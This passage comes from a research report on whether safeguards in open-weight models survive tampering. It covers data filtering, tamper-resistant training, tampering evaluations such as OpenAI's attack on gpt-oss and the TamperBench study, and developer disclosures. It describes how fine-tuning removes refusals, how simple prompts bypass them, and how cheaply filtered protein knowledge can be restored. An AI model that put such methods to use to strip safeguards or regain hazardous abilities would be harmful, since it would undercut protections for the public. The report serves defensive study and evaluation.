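The same calculation allows a rough comparison of the two experiments. On all of WMDP's biology questions, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance, and the strong filter removed 46%. Anthropic's filtering had a smaller effect, but of the same order of magnitude. Its unfiltered model also had less knowledge of the subject, so there was less to remove.

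Chen and colleagues did not try to fine-tune the lost knowledge back in. They left this to future research and referred to *Deep Ignorance*. That choice makes sense for Anthropic, which does not publish Claude's weights. It wanted to limit what its models could tell someone who got past the other safeguards, and a model that knows less is useful for that even if fine-tuning could teach it more. For an open-weight developer, whether fine-tuning can restore the knowledge matters most.

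### OpenAI attacks its own open model

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars by training the model further with OpenAI's own methods. Few outsiders could afford this kind of tampering evaluation.

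Removing the refusals was easy. The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests, and its general abilities stayed the same. On written questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored above the human experts, but it remained below them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Training for cyberattacks achieved little because the model had never refused those tasks and mostly failed through general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too soon.

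OpenAI compared the results with its threshold for "High" capability, the level at which a model meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological threat. It had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level. The altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and about the same as o3 on average in further tests with the nonprofit SecureBio. It scored slightly higher than other open-weight models on some tests, but OpenAI had not given those models the same additional training.

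OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work before release. It concluded that even a strong attacker would not bring the model to the "High" level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. It rested much more on the model's limited abilities than on the durability of any safeguard. Wallace and colleagues warned that small open models might reach the "High" level in future and that developers would then need new methods. They gave TAR and the Stanford work on self-destructing models as examples.

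The study also briefly covers filtering. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had reused the filters for weapons-related text that it built for GPT-4o, and had cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether this mattered, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. The two did about equally well on general tests. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology once both models had lost their refusals. It was not, and the team wrote that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

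Halving the biology text made so little difference that the researchers thought an attacker might gain equally little by adding more, which they found reassuring. But they did not put the removed documents back, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made the altered model more capable.

### Why the results differ

The three studies do not contradict each other as much as their conclusions suggest, because they tested different things.

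| | *Deep Ignorance* | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium", size not given | gpt-oss-120b |
| Change to the data | Nearly all flagged biology text removed | Text on four kinds of weapon removed | Older weapons filters reused; several biology datasets halved |
| Comparison | Same model without filter | Same model without filter | A different model, o4-mini |
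| Effect on hazardous knowledge | 42% to 46% of margin above chance lost | 33% lost | None visible |
| Fine-tuned on hazardous material | Yes, 305 million tokens | No | Yes, but without the removed documents |

The amount of text removed is probably the most important difference. If a fact appears in 200 documents, a filter that catches 98% of them leaves four, and the model may never learn the fact. Halving the data leaves 100, which is probably plenty for a large model. OpenAI also used its GPT-4o filters to remove the most hazardous material, but o4-mini's data may have gone through similar filters, in which case the comparison measures only the effect of halving the data.

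Using a different model for comparison makes a small effect hard to detect. Two models that do equally well on general tests can differ in biology for many reasons, such as their size or how their developers trained them to reason, and some of these could have hidden a loss from filtering. Anthropic's reduction of 2.9 points was detectable only because the two models were otherwise the same.

The tests also differed. WMDP mostly tests knowledge of facts. OpenAI's biology tests included finding errors in procedures and working out why an experiment had failed. A model that reasons well may be able to do some of this using general biology, which none of the filters was meant to remove. This explanation is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to use filtering on powerful models, because better filters would not help much. OpenAI's study cannot distinguish it from the other two explanations.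 That would require pretraining two models the size of gpt-oss on different data, which only a large company could easily afford.

### Filtering words instead of documents

In early 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) addressed the question of size, although with much smaller models. Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford, and Alec Radford, an independent researcher who had led the paper that introduced GPT-2, argued that removing whole documents is wasteful and also misses some unwanted content. If an article about growing vegetables contains one sentence about a disease, for example, a document filter must either keep that sentence or remove the whole article.

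The researchers filtered individual tokens. In one version, the unwanted tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them in the input. To choose which tokens to filter, the researchers labelled a sample of text using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable topics. They then trained a small classifier, which needs little compute, to label the rest.

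Rathi and Radford lacked the computing power to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they removed medical content from the training data and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria when asked about them. These models kept their scores in science and the humanities, with a slight loss in biology.

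They measured the effect in computing power. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth as much to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. This is encouraging, but it does not settle the question about gpt-oss, which has more than sixty times as many parameters as the largest model they tested.

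Document filtering, the method that O'Brien and colleagues and Anthropic had used, did less well under fine-tuning. The researchers counted how many tokens of medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. Models trained with tokens blanked out needed 13 times as much text as models treated with RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, while models trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, document filtering was more than ten times as durable as the best methods for finished models. The two studies differed in subject, filter and measure, so it is hard to say which figure a developer should expect. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining, whichever method had protected them.

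Token filtering also made it easier to train a model to refuse questions on the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused anything else. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think that a model can easily tell words it has learned from words it has not. The model with blanked-out tokens was poor at telling two medical fields apart, so a developer could not use this method to allow questions on one filtered subject and refuse them on another.

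### Confining knowledge to part of the model

All these methods depend on finding the hazardous text. In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tried to make mistakes in this step less harmful. *Beyond Data Filtering* improved on gradient routing, a 2024 method that stores a subject in one part of the network. The researchers set aside a small share of the model's units for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled hazardous, only those units learn from it. When it trains on text labelled safe, those units are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved units to zero.

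The method's advantage comes from how it handles unlabelled text. Once the reserved units begin to specialise in a subject, they tend to absorb further material on it, even material the classifier missed. The team showed this with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing its Spanish. When part of the Spanish text was left unlabelled, data filtering quickly became less effective, while the new method lost effectiveness much more slowly.

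In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model of 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Their method struck a better balance between removing that knowledge and keeping everything else than filtering did, but it needed about 6% more computation. It was no more durable than filtering. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the lost ability, compared with 85 million and 92 million for two data filters and 13 million for RMU.

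Anthropic continued this line of work in July 2026 with *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which describes a method called GRAM for keeping dual-use knowledge in separate modules that the developer can switch on or off. A company could give trusted biologists the full model and everyone else a version with some modules switched off. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its largest models. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

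Anthropic is interested in access control, in which a developer keeps versions of the model with and without the hazardous part and decides who gets which. Nobody can do that once the weights are public, so an open-weight developer would have to delete the hazardous part before release.

### Training for safe behaviour from the start

The methods so far remove knowledge, whereas *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses pretraining to shape behaviour. The team, three of whom had helped to develop circuit breaking, trained a classifier to separate safe from unsafe web text. They then rewrote unsafe text to present the same material in a safer context, instead of simply discarding it, and added invented examples of refusals to the pretraining data. The hope is that a model that learns to refuse from the start of training will lose this behaviour less easily than one that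 learns it at the end.

O'Brien and colleagues tested part of this idea on two of the *Safety Pretraining* team's 1.7-billion-parameter models, an ordinary one and one whose data had been filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. When they fine-tuned both on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average. It was also much easier to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples. These results contrast sharply with the biology results, though the models were small and the test didn't cover every step in the *Safety Pretraining* recipe.

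O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better against some harms than others because only some depend on precise facts. A model needs such facts to explain how a virus spreads, and they occur in a small number of documents, so a filter can remove them. It needs no special facts to insult someone or agree to a harmful request, and can learn how from a few examples. Seeing bad behaviour in training may even help a model to recognise and avoid it. If this is right, filtering suits biological and chemical weapons much better than harassment or fraud, for which developers will need another kind of safeguard.

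### Whether the frontier labs left this work to others

Frontier labs did take part in research on data filtering. Anthropic published a filtering experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, and its staff or fellows took part in at least three later studies of related methods. OpenAI tested the effect of its own filtering and published a disappointing result. Labs had also used filtering before they published research on it. The filters for gpt-oss, for example, came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs use some basic form of filtering.

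But publishing a study, using a method in a product and disclosing that use are different contributions, and few labs have made all three.

| Lab | Published research | Reported use in products | Details of that use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four studies of filtering or related methods | Filtering of harmful text for Claude | Few |
| OpenAI | One comparison, within the gpt-oss study | GPT-4o and gpt-oss | Source of the filters; several biology datasets halved |
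| Google DeepMind | None evident | Gemma | Few |
| Meta | None evident | Llama | Few |

A published study helps other developers even if its authors never use the method. For example, a company that releases open weights could copy the classifier design or token filter from Anthropic's published research. Using a method in a product may protect the public, but outsiders learn nothing from it unless the company explains what it did. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several developers mentioned filtering their data for safety, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. A brief mention of filtering in a model's documentation is therefore weak evidence of protection. OpenAI disclosed more than most developers, and its own comparison found no benefit from filtering.

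The claim is more accurate for durability. Researchers at the labs measured how much fine-tuning restores filtered knowledge, but their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters and the filtered subject was medicine. A nonprofit and a government institute ran the largest public experiment on whether filtering keeps hazardous biology out of a model under sustained attack. OpenAI could have run a much larger one by training gpt-oss on the documents it had removed, but it did not. Other researchers cannot run that experiment without knowing which documents OpenAI removed.

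## October 2025 to mid-2026: what developers of open models reported and how defences held up

By the autumn of 2025, researchers had published dozens of defences for open-weight models and had good evidence that filtering pretraining data could protect some of these models. Developers documented little use of this work. In a survey of ten popular families of language models, Casper and colleagues found that six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, one reported a tampering evaluation, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Most of the defences covered by tests published in 2026 failed, which suggests one reason why no developer mentioned tamper-resistant training.

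### How the survey chose models and safeguards

Casper and colleagues used Hugging Face download figures from 15 October 2025. Among the organisations that had released a large general-purpose model that year, they chose the ten with the most all-time downloads, then selected the most downloaded model from each. They counted different sizes of a model as one family if the company described them in the same document, as Alibaba did with Qwen3. This method finds the models people use most, which are not always the most capable.

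They then added image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. They searched each model's technical report or model card (a shorter document on how a model was made and its intended uses) for five kinds of safeguard: safety-related curation of the training data, tamper-resistant training (including unlearning), tampering evaluations, staged deployment and model provenance. Staged deployment gives people partial access before full release, for example by keeping some of the model on the developer's servers. Provenance methods, such as a watermark in the weights, are ways to trace a model and its modified descendants.

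The survey left out content filters and ordinary refusal training, because developers also use both on closed models and people with the weights can easily remove them. For each safeguard it covered, it recorded whether the documentation gave it no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a whole section or paper. The ratings therefore measure how much a developer wrote, and Casper and colleagues warn against reading them as a scorecard.

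### What the developers reported

| Developer | Model | Safety-related data curation | Tampering evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Paragraph | Separate paper |
| Google | Gemma 3 | One to three sentences | No mention |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | Paragraph | No mention |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-Nano | Paragraph | No mention |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Section | No mention |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | One to three sentences | No mention |
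| DeepSeek | R1 | No mention | No mention |
| LG AI Research | EXAONE-Deep | No mention | No mention |
| GSAI-ML | LLaDA-8B | No mention | No mention |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or provenance.

IBM wrote the most about its data, and OpenAI was the only developer to report on more than one kind of safeguard. But the count of six overstates the evidence for durable safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that some of the paragraph-length descriptions are about safety fine-tuning in the middle or at the end of training, not about filtering the pretraining data. An attacker can undo safety fine-tuning much more easily than the effects of filtering.

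In the survey, Casper and colleagues give three possible explanations for the gaps: developers may not use these methods, they may use them without documenting it, or the methods may not yet work well enough.

The third explanation is plausible for several of the empty categories. Fine-tuning, compression and other common changes to a model can make existing watermarks undetectable. One form of staged deployment would publish a model encrypted, but current techniques are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

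Immature technology is a weaker excuse for not running tampering evaluations. OpenAI had shown in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* that a developer can attack its own model before release, and a much simpler test would still be informative. Some of the other nine developers may have run such tests privately, but the people deciding whether to use or regulate their models would not have had the results.

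Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA had also released separate models that screen requests and answers for harmful content, but these are removable safeguards.

Developers of image and video generators reported even less, although people were already misusing their models. They mentioned safety-related data curation for only two of the six models in the survey's table, Black Forest Labs' FLUX and Alibaba's Wan2.x, and in no more than three sentences each.

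Filtering may also do less for image generators than for language models. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), researchers trained generators on images with different shares of unsafe material. Even a model trained on no unsafe images produced some, apparently by combining what it learned from safe ones. The unsafe rate was 23.1% when the training images were real rather than synthetic. Further training on only safe images raised the unsafe rate of every model they tested. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, harmless fine-tuning did not change the filtered language models' hazard scores. This difference fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering works best when a harm depends on precise facts, which an indecent picture does not require.

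### What newer documentation adds

Google published more about its next generation of open models, but not much more about filtering. It released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, according to AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an assessment of the company's public summary of its training data. The description of pretraining in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which states that it was done to keep out test questions and to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances" and of the model reciting its training text. Later passages mention removing some personal and other sensitive data. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, adds that the company screened for child sexual abuse material at several stages and filtered for quality and safety in line with its policies.

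Those policies cover sexual content, hate speech, harassment and instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm. They do not mention biological or chemical weapons, the subjects for which the evidence that filtering works is strongest. Google also gives no figures for how much it removed or what effect this had. Meanwhile, the models have become far more capable. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, about twice the 42.4% scored by the largest Gemma 3 model.

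Google tested Gemma 4 "without safety filters" and reported few violations of its policies. This is a sensible way to test an open model, but it doesn't test resistance to tampering, because the model still had its refusal training. Neither document reports an attempt to remove that training, or any training meant to make removal harder.

NVIDIA described its safety data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, in detail, but the data was for fine-tuning. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company started with about 45,000 English examples, each with an answer written to fit a policy for that kind of request. It had them translated into six other languages and back to check the meaning, then discarded the 10% to 15% whose meaning had changed too much. The final set had about 135,000 examples. For a smaller model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a classifier that screened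 the answers used in fine-tuning.

Examples in several languages should help a model refuse harmful requests in German or Japanese. They probably do little against tampering, because Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on English examples removed refusals in other languages too.

DeepSeek's account of its pretraining data still gives no safety purpose for filtering. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes removing mass-produced and templated web pages, because training on too much machine-written text can make a model worse. DeepSeek also prioritised long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. This is a reasonable way to improve a model, but the hazardous biology texts collected for the WMDP benchmark came from scientific papers, so a developer that adds papers without screening them is likely to add some of this material too. DeepSeek may have screened its data without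 reporting it, which is consistent with the survey's caution.

Since gpt-oss, OpenAI has published two more open-weight models, both called gpt-oss-safeguard. heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model* describes them as tools that companies can use to classify content under their own rules. NVIDIA released a similar tool, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, in June 2026. Both companies' tools are more useful than a fixed filter because businesses can adapt them to their own policies, but they can be removed too.

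It is unclear whether Microsoft, IBM and Alibaba reported more about their 2026 models than about the models in the survey. It is also unclear what Meta, which was not among the survey's ten organisations, reported about its recent open releases.

| Developer | Newer release | What the documentation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 4 | Categories of filtered data, without amounts; no tampering evaluation |
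| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 | Details of safety fine-tuning; a separate content filter |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Web filtering for quality, with no safety purpose given |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard | Separate models for classifying content |
| Microsoft, IBM, Alibaba, Meta | Various | Unclear |

### How defences fared in outside tests

In 2026, developers would have had trouble finding a reliable method of tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues concluded that attackers could undo ordinary safety fine-tuning and unlearning within dozens of steps, and the best defences within several hundred. Defences that survived repeated fine-tuning usually reduced the model's general knowledge or fluency considerably.

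The defences' builders report much larger figures than these. Part of the gap may come from the units, because builders often count examples, and a model can process many examples in one step. At 32 examples per step, for instance, 10,000 examples take about 310 steps. But outside testers also tried attacks that the builders had not, and some defences failed against them.

Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could apply tamper-resistant training for longer, or during pretraining, and could prepare a model for a wider range of attacks. They also suggest that researchers could study filtered models, which really do lack knowledge of a subject, and try to reproduce their internal state in a finished model. It is possible, however, that no method applied after pretraining can remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

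The existing defences were difficult to compare because each team had chosen its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of attack. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to eight billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence, including TAR and circuit breaking. For these, *TamperBench* used the weights that the defences' inventors had released.

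Six of the attacks fine-tuned a model on harmful data. Two used harmless data, to represent a business that weakens a model by accident, and one changed the model's internal activations without altering its weights. The team tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, about 7,500 trials in total, so a defence could not pass just because the attacker had first chosen a poor setting.

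The team scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, because an attack can make a model willing to help but too damaged to be of much use. Without this condition, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

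Every model was seriously vulnerable to at least one attack. The most effective attack on each model raised its harmfulness score above 0.74, and to between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, but by less. In a smaller set of tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter as the small ones.

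Of the five defended models, TAR had the lowest worst-case harmfulness score, 0.12 below that of the undefended Llama. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Most of this loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. Since the harmfulness score depends partly on how convincing an answer is, a less capable model may score lower just because it writes worse answers.

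Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, using the settings the inventors recommended. On the two models with chat training, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from at least 38% to between 7% and 9%, and those models' average harmfulness was still at least 0.70. TAR, the seventh, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

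Some inventors had designed their defences for a weaker attacker, so the team repeated part of the experiment with an attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. They also searched for better settings for two of the defences. One of these, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but on another model it only reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, both defences still failed on every model, with scores of at least 0.82.

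The weaker attack is reasonably realistic for a customer who gets some harmful examples past a company's fine-tuning service, or for a business whose data contains a few by accident. But someone who has downloaded the weights can use as much harmful data as they like, so these defences may be more useful for hosted models than for the open-weight models that need them most.

*TamperBench* tests whether a model keeps refusing, not whether it lacks hazardous knowledge. Its results therefore are not evidence against data filtering, and they do not overturn TAR's main result, which was about hazardous knowledge. The benchmark also reports the damage an attack achieves but not the number of steps it needs, so it does not measure how long a defence delays an attacker.

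Attackers may not need to fine-tune a model. The simpler attacks that Kuo and colleagues used against TAR also worked against SEAM, a newer defence, with success rates of up to 96%.

Outside testing of this kind depends partly on developers' permission. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect researchers from legal action over good-faith safety tests, and that some create legal or technical obstacles to such tests. Researchers can run these tests once the weights are published, but they may still hesitate if the licence seems to forbid it.

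### Who was working on the problem by 2026

The survey's 22 authors came mostly from universities, nonprofits and government. They included researchers at MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon, the Canadian institutes Mila and Vector, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the British think tank Demos. Four listed UK AISI as an affiliation, and none listed a frontier lab. One worked at Hugging Face, which hosts most of the models in question.

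*TamperBench* had 11 authors, from FAR.AI, the universities of Waterloo and Toronto, ETH Zurich, MIT and other research institutes. Again, none listed a frontier lab as an affiliation. Stephen Casper and Kellin Pelrine worked on both papers. The Center for AI Safety provided the computing power, as it had for TAR and for the 2023 attack on Llama 2. Coefficient Giving and the German research ministry supported three authors, and a Canadian research council and a University of Waterloo endowment supported another. Kuo, Smith and Yadav worked at Carnegie Mellon, and Yadav also worked at the Simons Institute in Berkeley.

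Companies made nearly all the models these researchers examined, but people outside the companies checked the documentation, built a common test and attacked the defences. The main exception was OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss, which needed resources that few outsiders had, whereas *TamperBench* used small models and a nonprofit's computing cluster. Cost only partly explains this division of work, because any of the ten developers could have afforded to run a test like *TamperBench* on its own model before releasing it.

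## July to November 2026: developers of open models adopt filtering as its limits are measured

The ten developers in the 2025 survey had written little about durable safeguards. In the second half of 2026, two companies outside the survey, Thinking Machines and Moonshot AI, explained in more detail what they had done before publishing a model's weights. Moonshot also reported how its model would have performed without filtering. Meanwhile, researchers from UK AISI, Oxford and elsewhere found that less than $80 of fine-tuning could undo a protein model's filtering. *Deep Ignorance*'s first author worried that companies were relying on filtering too much.

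### Thinking Machines tests its models without refusals

Thinking Machines is an AI company that runs Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models on the company's own servers. In July 2026 it released two open-weight language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. At the end of the month it published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains why it released them and sets out a policy for later releases.

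Thinking Machines staff tested the models on dangerous subjects, general misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release, including FAR.AI, which examined help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. Of the ten developers in the survey, only OpenAI had reported a tampering evaluation of this kind.

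Thinking Machines ran this last test because fine-tuning can strip out safety training, so refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard". It found that the altered models gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models did, but it published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the comparison was. The attack also seems to have been weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to be better at dangerous tasks, whereas Thinking Machines describes only training its models to comply. Its test therefore measured the dangerous abilities the models already had, without measuring how much an attacker could add through further training.

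The decision to release Inkling therefore rested on its limited abilities, as OpenAI's decision about gpt-oss had. Thinking Machines asked whether its models would add much to the risk from open-weight models already available. That test is reasonable for a single release, but every new model raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases could each pass and still add up to a large increase in risk.

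For stronger models, Thinking Machines hopes to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. Like O'Brien and colleagues, it suggests that much hazardous biology consists of specific findings in particular documents, which a developer could leave out of the training data. It credits the research on filtering to Anthropic, a frontier lab; EleutherAI, a nonprofit; and UK AISI, a government institute. The company calls filtering an open research question and does not report using it on Inkling.

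The company's policy also relies on staged release, which none of the ten surveyed developers had mentioned. A model might first go to people who defend computer systems, then to the public through a monitored service, and only later, if the evidence supports it, become available for download. Before then, customers might be able to fine-tune the model on Tinker, while the company watches for misuse and can cut off access. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this arrangement because it sells the fine-tuning service. Still, the arrangement would let outside researchers attack a model's safeguards while the developer can still change them.

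### Computing credits for outside research

In August, the company offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* suggests several subjects, two of which are directly about durable safeguards:

- **Classifiers for hazardous data.** Researchers would look for ways to find dangerous material in very large datasets without discarding much ordinary science, even when the material is paraphrased or disguised. They would also test what a model can still learn from the text that passes the filter.
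- **Tamper-resistant training.** Researchers would try to make safeguards survive both deliberate attacks and ordinary fine-tuning. A defence would have to withstand attacks that its inventors had not used in training, which is where many earlier defences failed. Evidence that such a defence is impossible would also be welcome.

Another suggested project would measure how far safeguards weaken as an attacker spends more time, data or effort.

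Tinker fine-tunes existing models, so a recipient could not use the credits to pretrain a filtered model, and $50,000 is only about a tenth of what the computing for *Deep Ignorance* cost. But that amount could pay for hundreds of fine-tuning attacks on small models if Tinker's prices are close to the cost of renting chips. It is unclear who has received credits so far.

### Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

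Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts at tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

The extra training also made the model better at hacking. Maier's newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security material in the mid-training data, which is selected text that a model learns from after the main part of pretraining. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to publish weights that would "extend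 the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

*Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of pretraining. K3.1 Pro began as Kimi K3, and none of the accounts of its release mentions a new pretraining run. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking is probably still in the weights, and Moonshot's filtering only limited what the model learned afterwards. TechInformed reported that Moonshot published K3's weights after the British and American government tests, so people can also download K3 itself.

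Moonshot measured the effect with its own unpublished test. The model received a short hint and the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to exploit the flaw. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
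| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |

Without filtering, further training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model still scores more than twice as high as K3 on these tasks, but it fails twice as many of them as the unfiltered version and scores below a rival open model that the unfiltered version would have beaten. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of avoiding a new record rather than making the model harmless.

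Even the difference of 9.5 points is uncertain. The smallest test that could produce all four scores has 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 7, 17, 18 and 19. If the test was that small, the filtered model solved two fewer tasks than the unfiltered one, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Moonshot's scores are also not directly comparable with results from other tests. K3 solved a third of these tasks, but in the joint British and American test it did not run arbitrary code in any of 41 exploit tasks. Those tasks all involved V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and may have been much harder.

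If the small effect is real, it supports the suspicion that hacking ability is hard to filter out because it depends on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. But the company also filtered late in training, so its experiment doesn't show how much filtering from the beginning would achieve.

According to Maier, Moonshot also argues for release because K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months, and because open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. The first argument depends mostly on Moonshot's own test, which nobody outside the company can repeat.

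### What outsiders have tested since the release

Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, but uses only about 104 billion at a time.

Four days later, FAR.AI reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once the researchers had bypassed its refusals. When refusals are this easy to bypass, the main protection left inside the model is any gap in its knowledge or abilities.

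Nobody is known to have tested whether fine-tuning restores the hacking ability that Moonshot held back, and no account of the release mentions a tampering evaluation by Moonshot. An outside team would need enough chips to train an extremely large model, and would have to use different data and a different test from Moonshot's. The model's size may also deter casual attackers for a while. But once one capable group succeeds, it can publish the altered model for others to use.

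### Filtering in protein models fails for about $80

Three days after Moonshot's announcement, UK AISI published a study of how durable filtering is in another kind of open-weight model. The protein language models in this study learn by guessing amino acids that researchers have hidden in a sequence. Biologists use such models to predict how proteins behave, but the models might also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

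Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. In 2025, Scale AI, working with Princeton, the University of Maryland, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, reported that harmful knowledge may persist in such models despite filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. Researchers lacked an unfiltered copy of the same model for comparison.

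Maiwald and colleagues trained both kinds at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and their broadest removed all viral proteins and close relatives. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but at 650 million parameters its effect was only about 1.6 times as large.

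Filtering worked well until someone attacked it. At every size, the filtered models predicted viral sequences worse than the unfiltered ones did, and other proteins about as well. The effect grew with model size. In one test, the team compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

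Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. Filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, so an average over all viruses is a poor guide to its effect on any particular one.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins left out of their training data, until the models predicted viral sequences as well as the unfiltered ones did. The table shows the cost for one large group of viral proteins. The costs for the smaller models are based on the rate the paper used for the largest one, $4 per hour on an H100 chip.

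| Parameters | Computing cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | About $1 to $1.50 |
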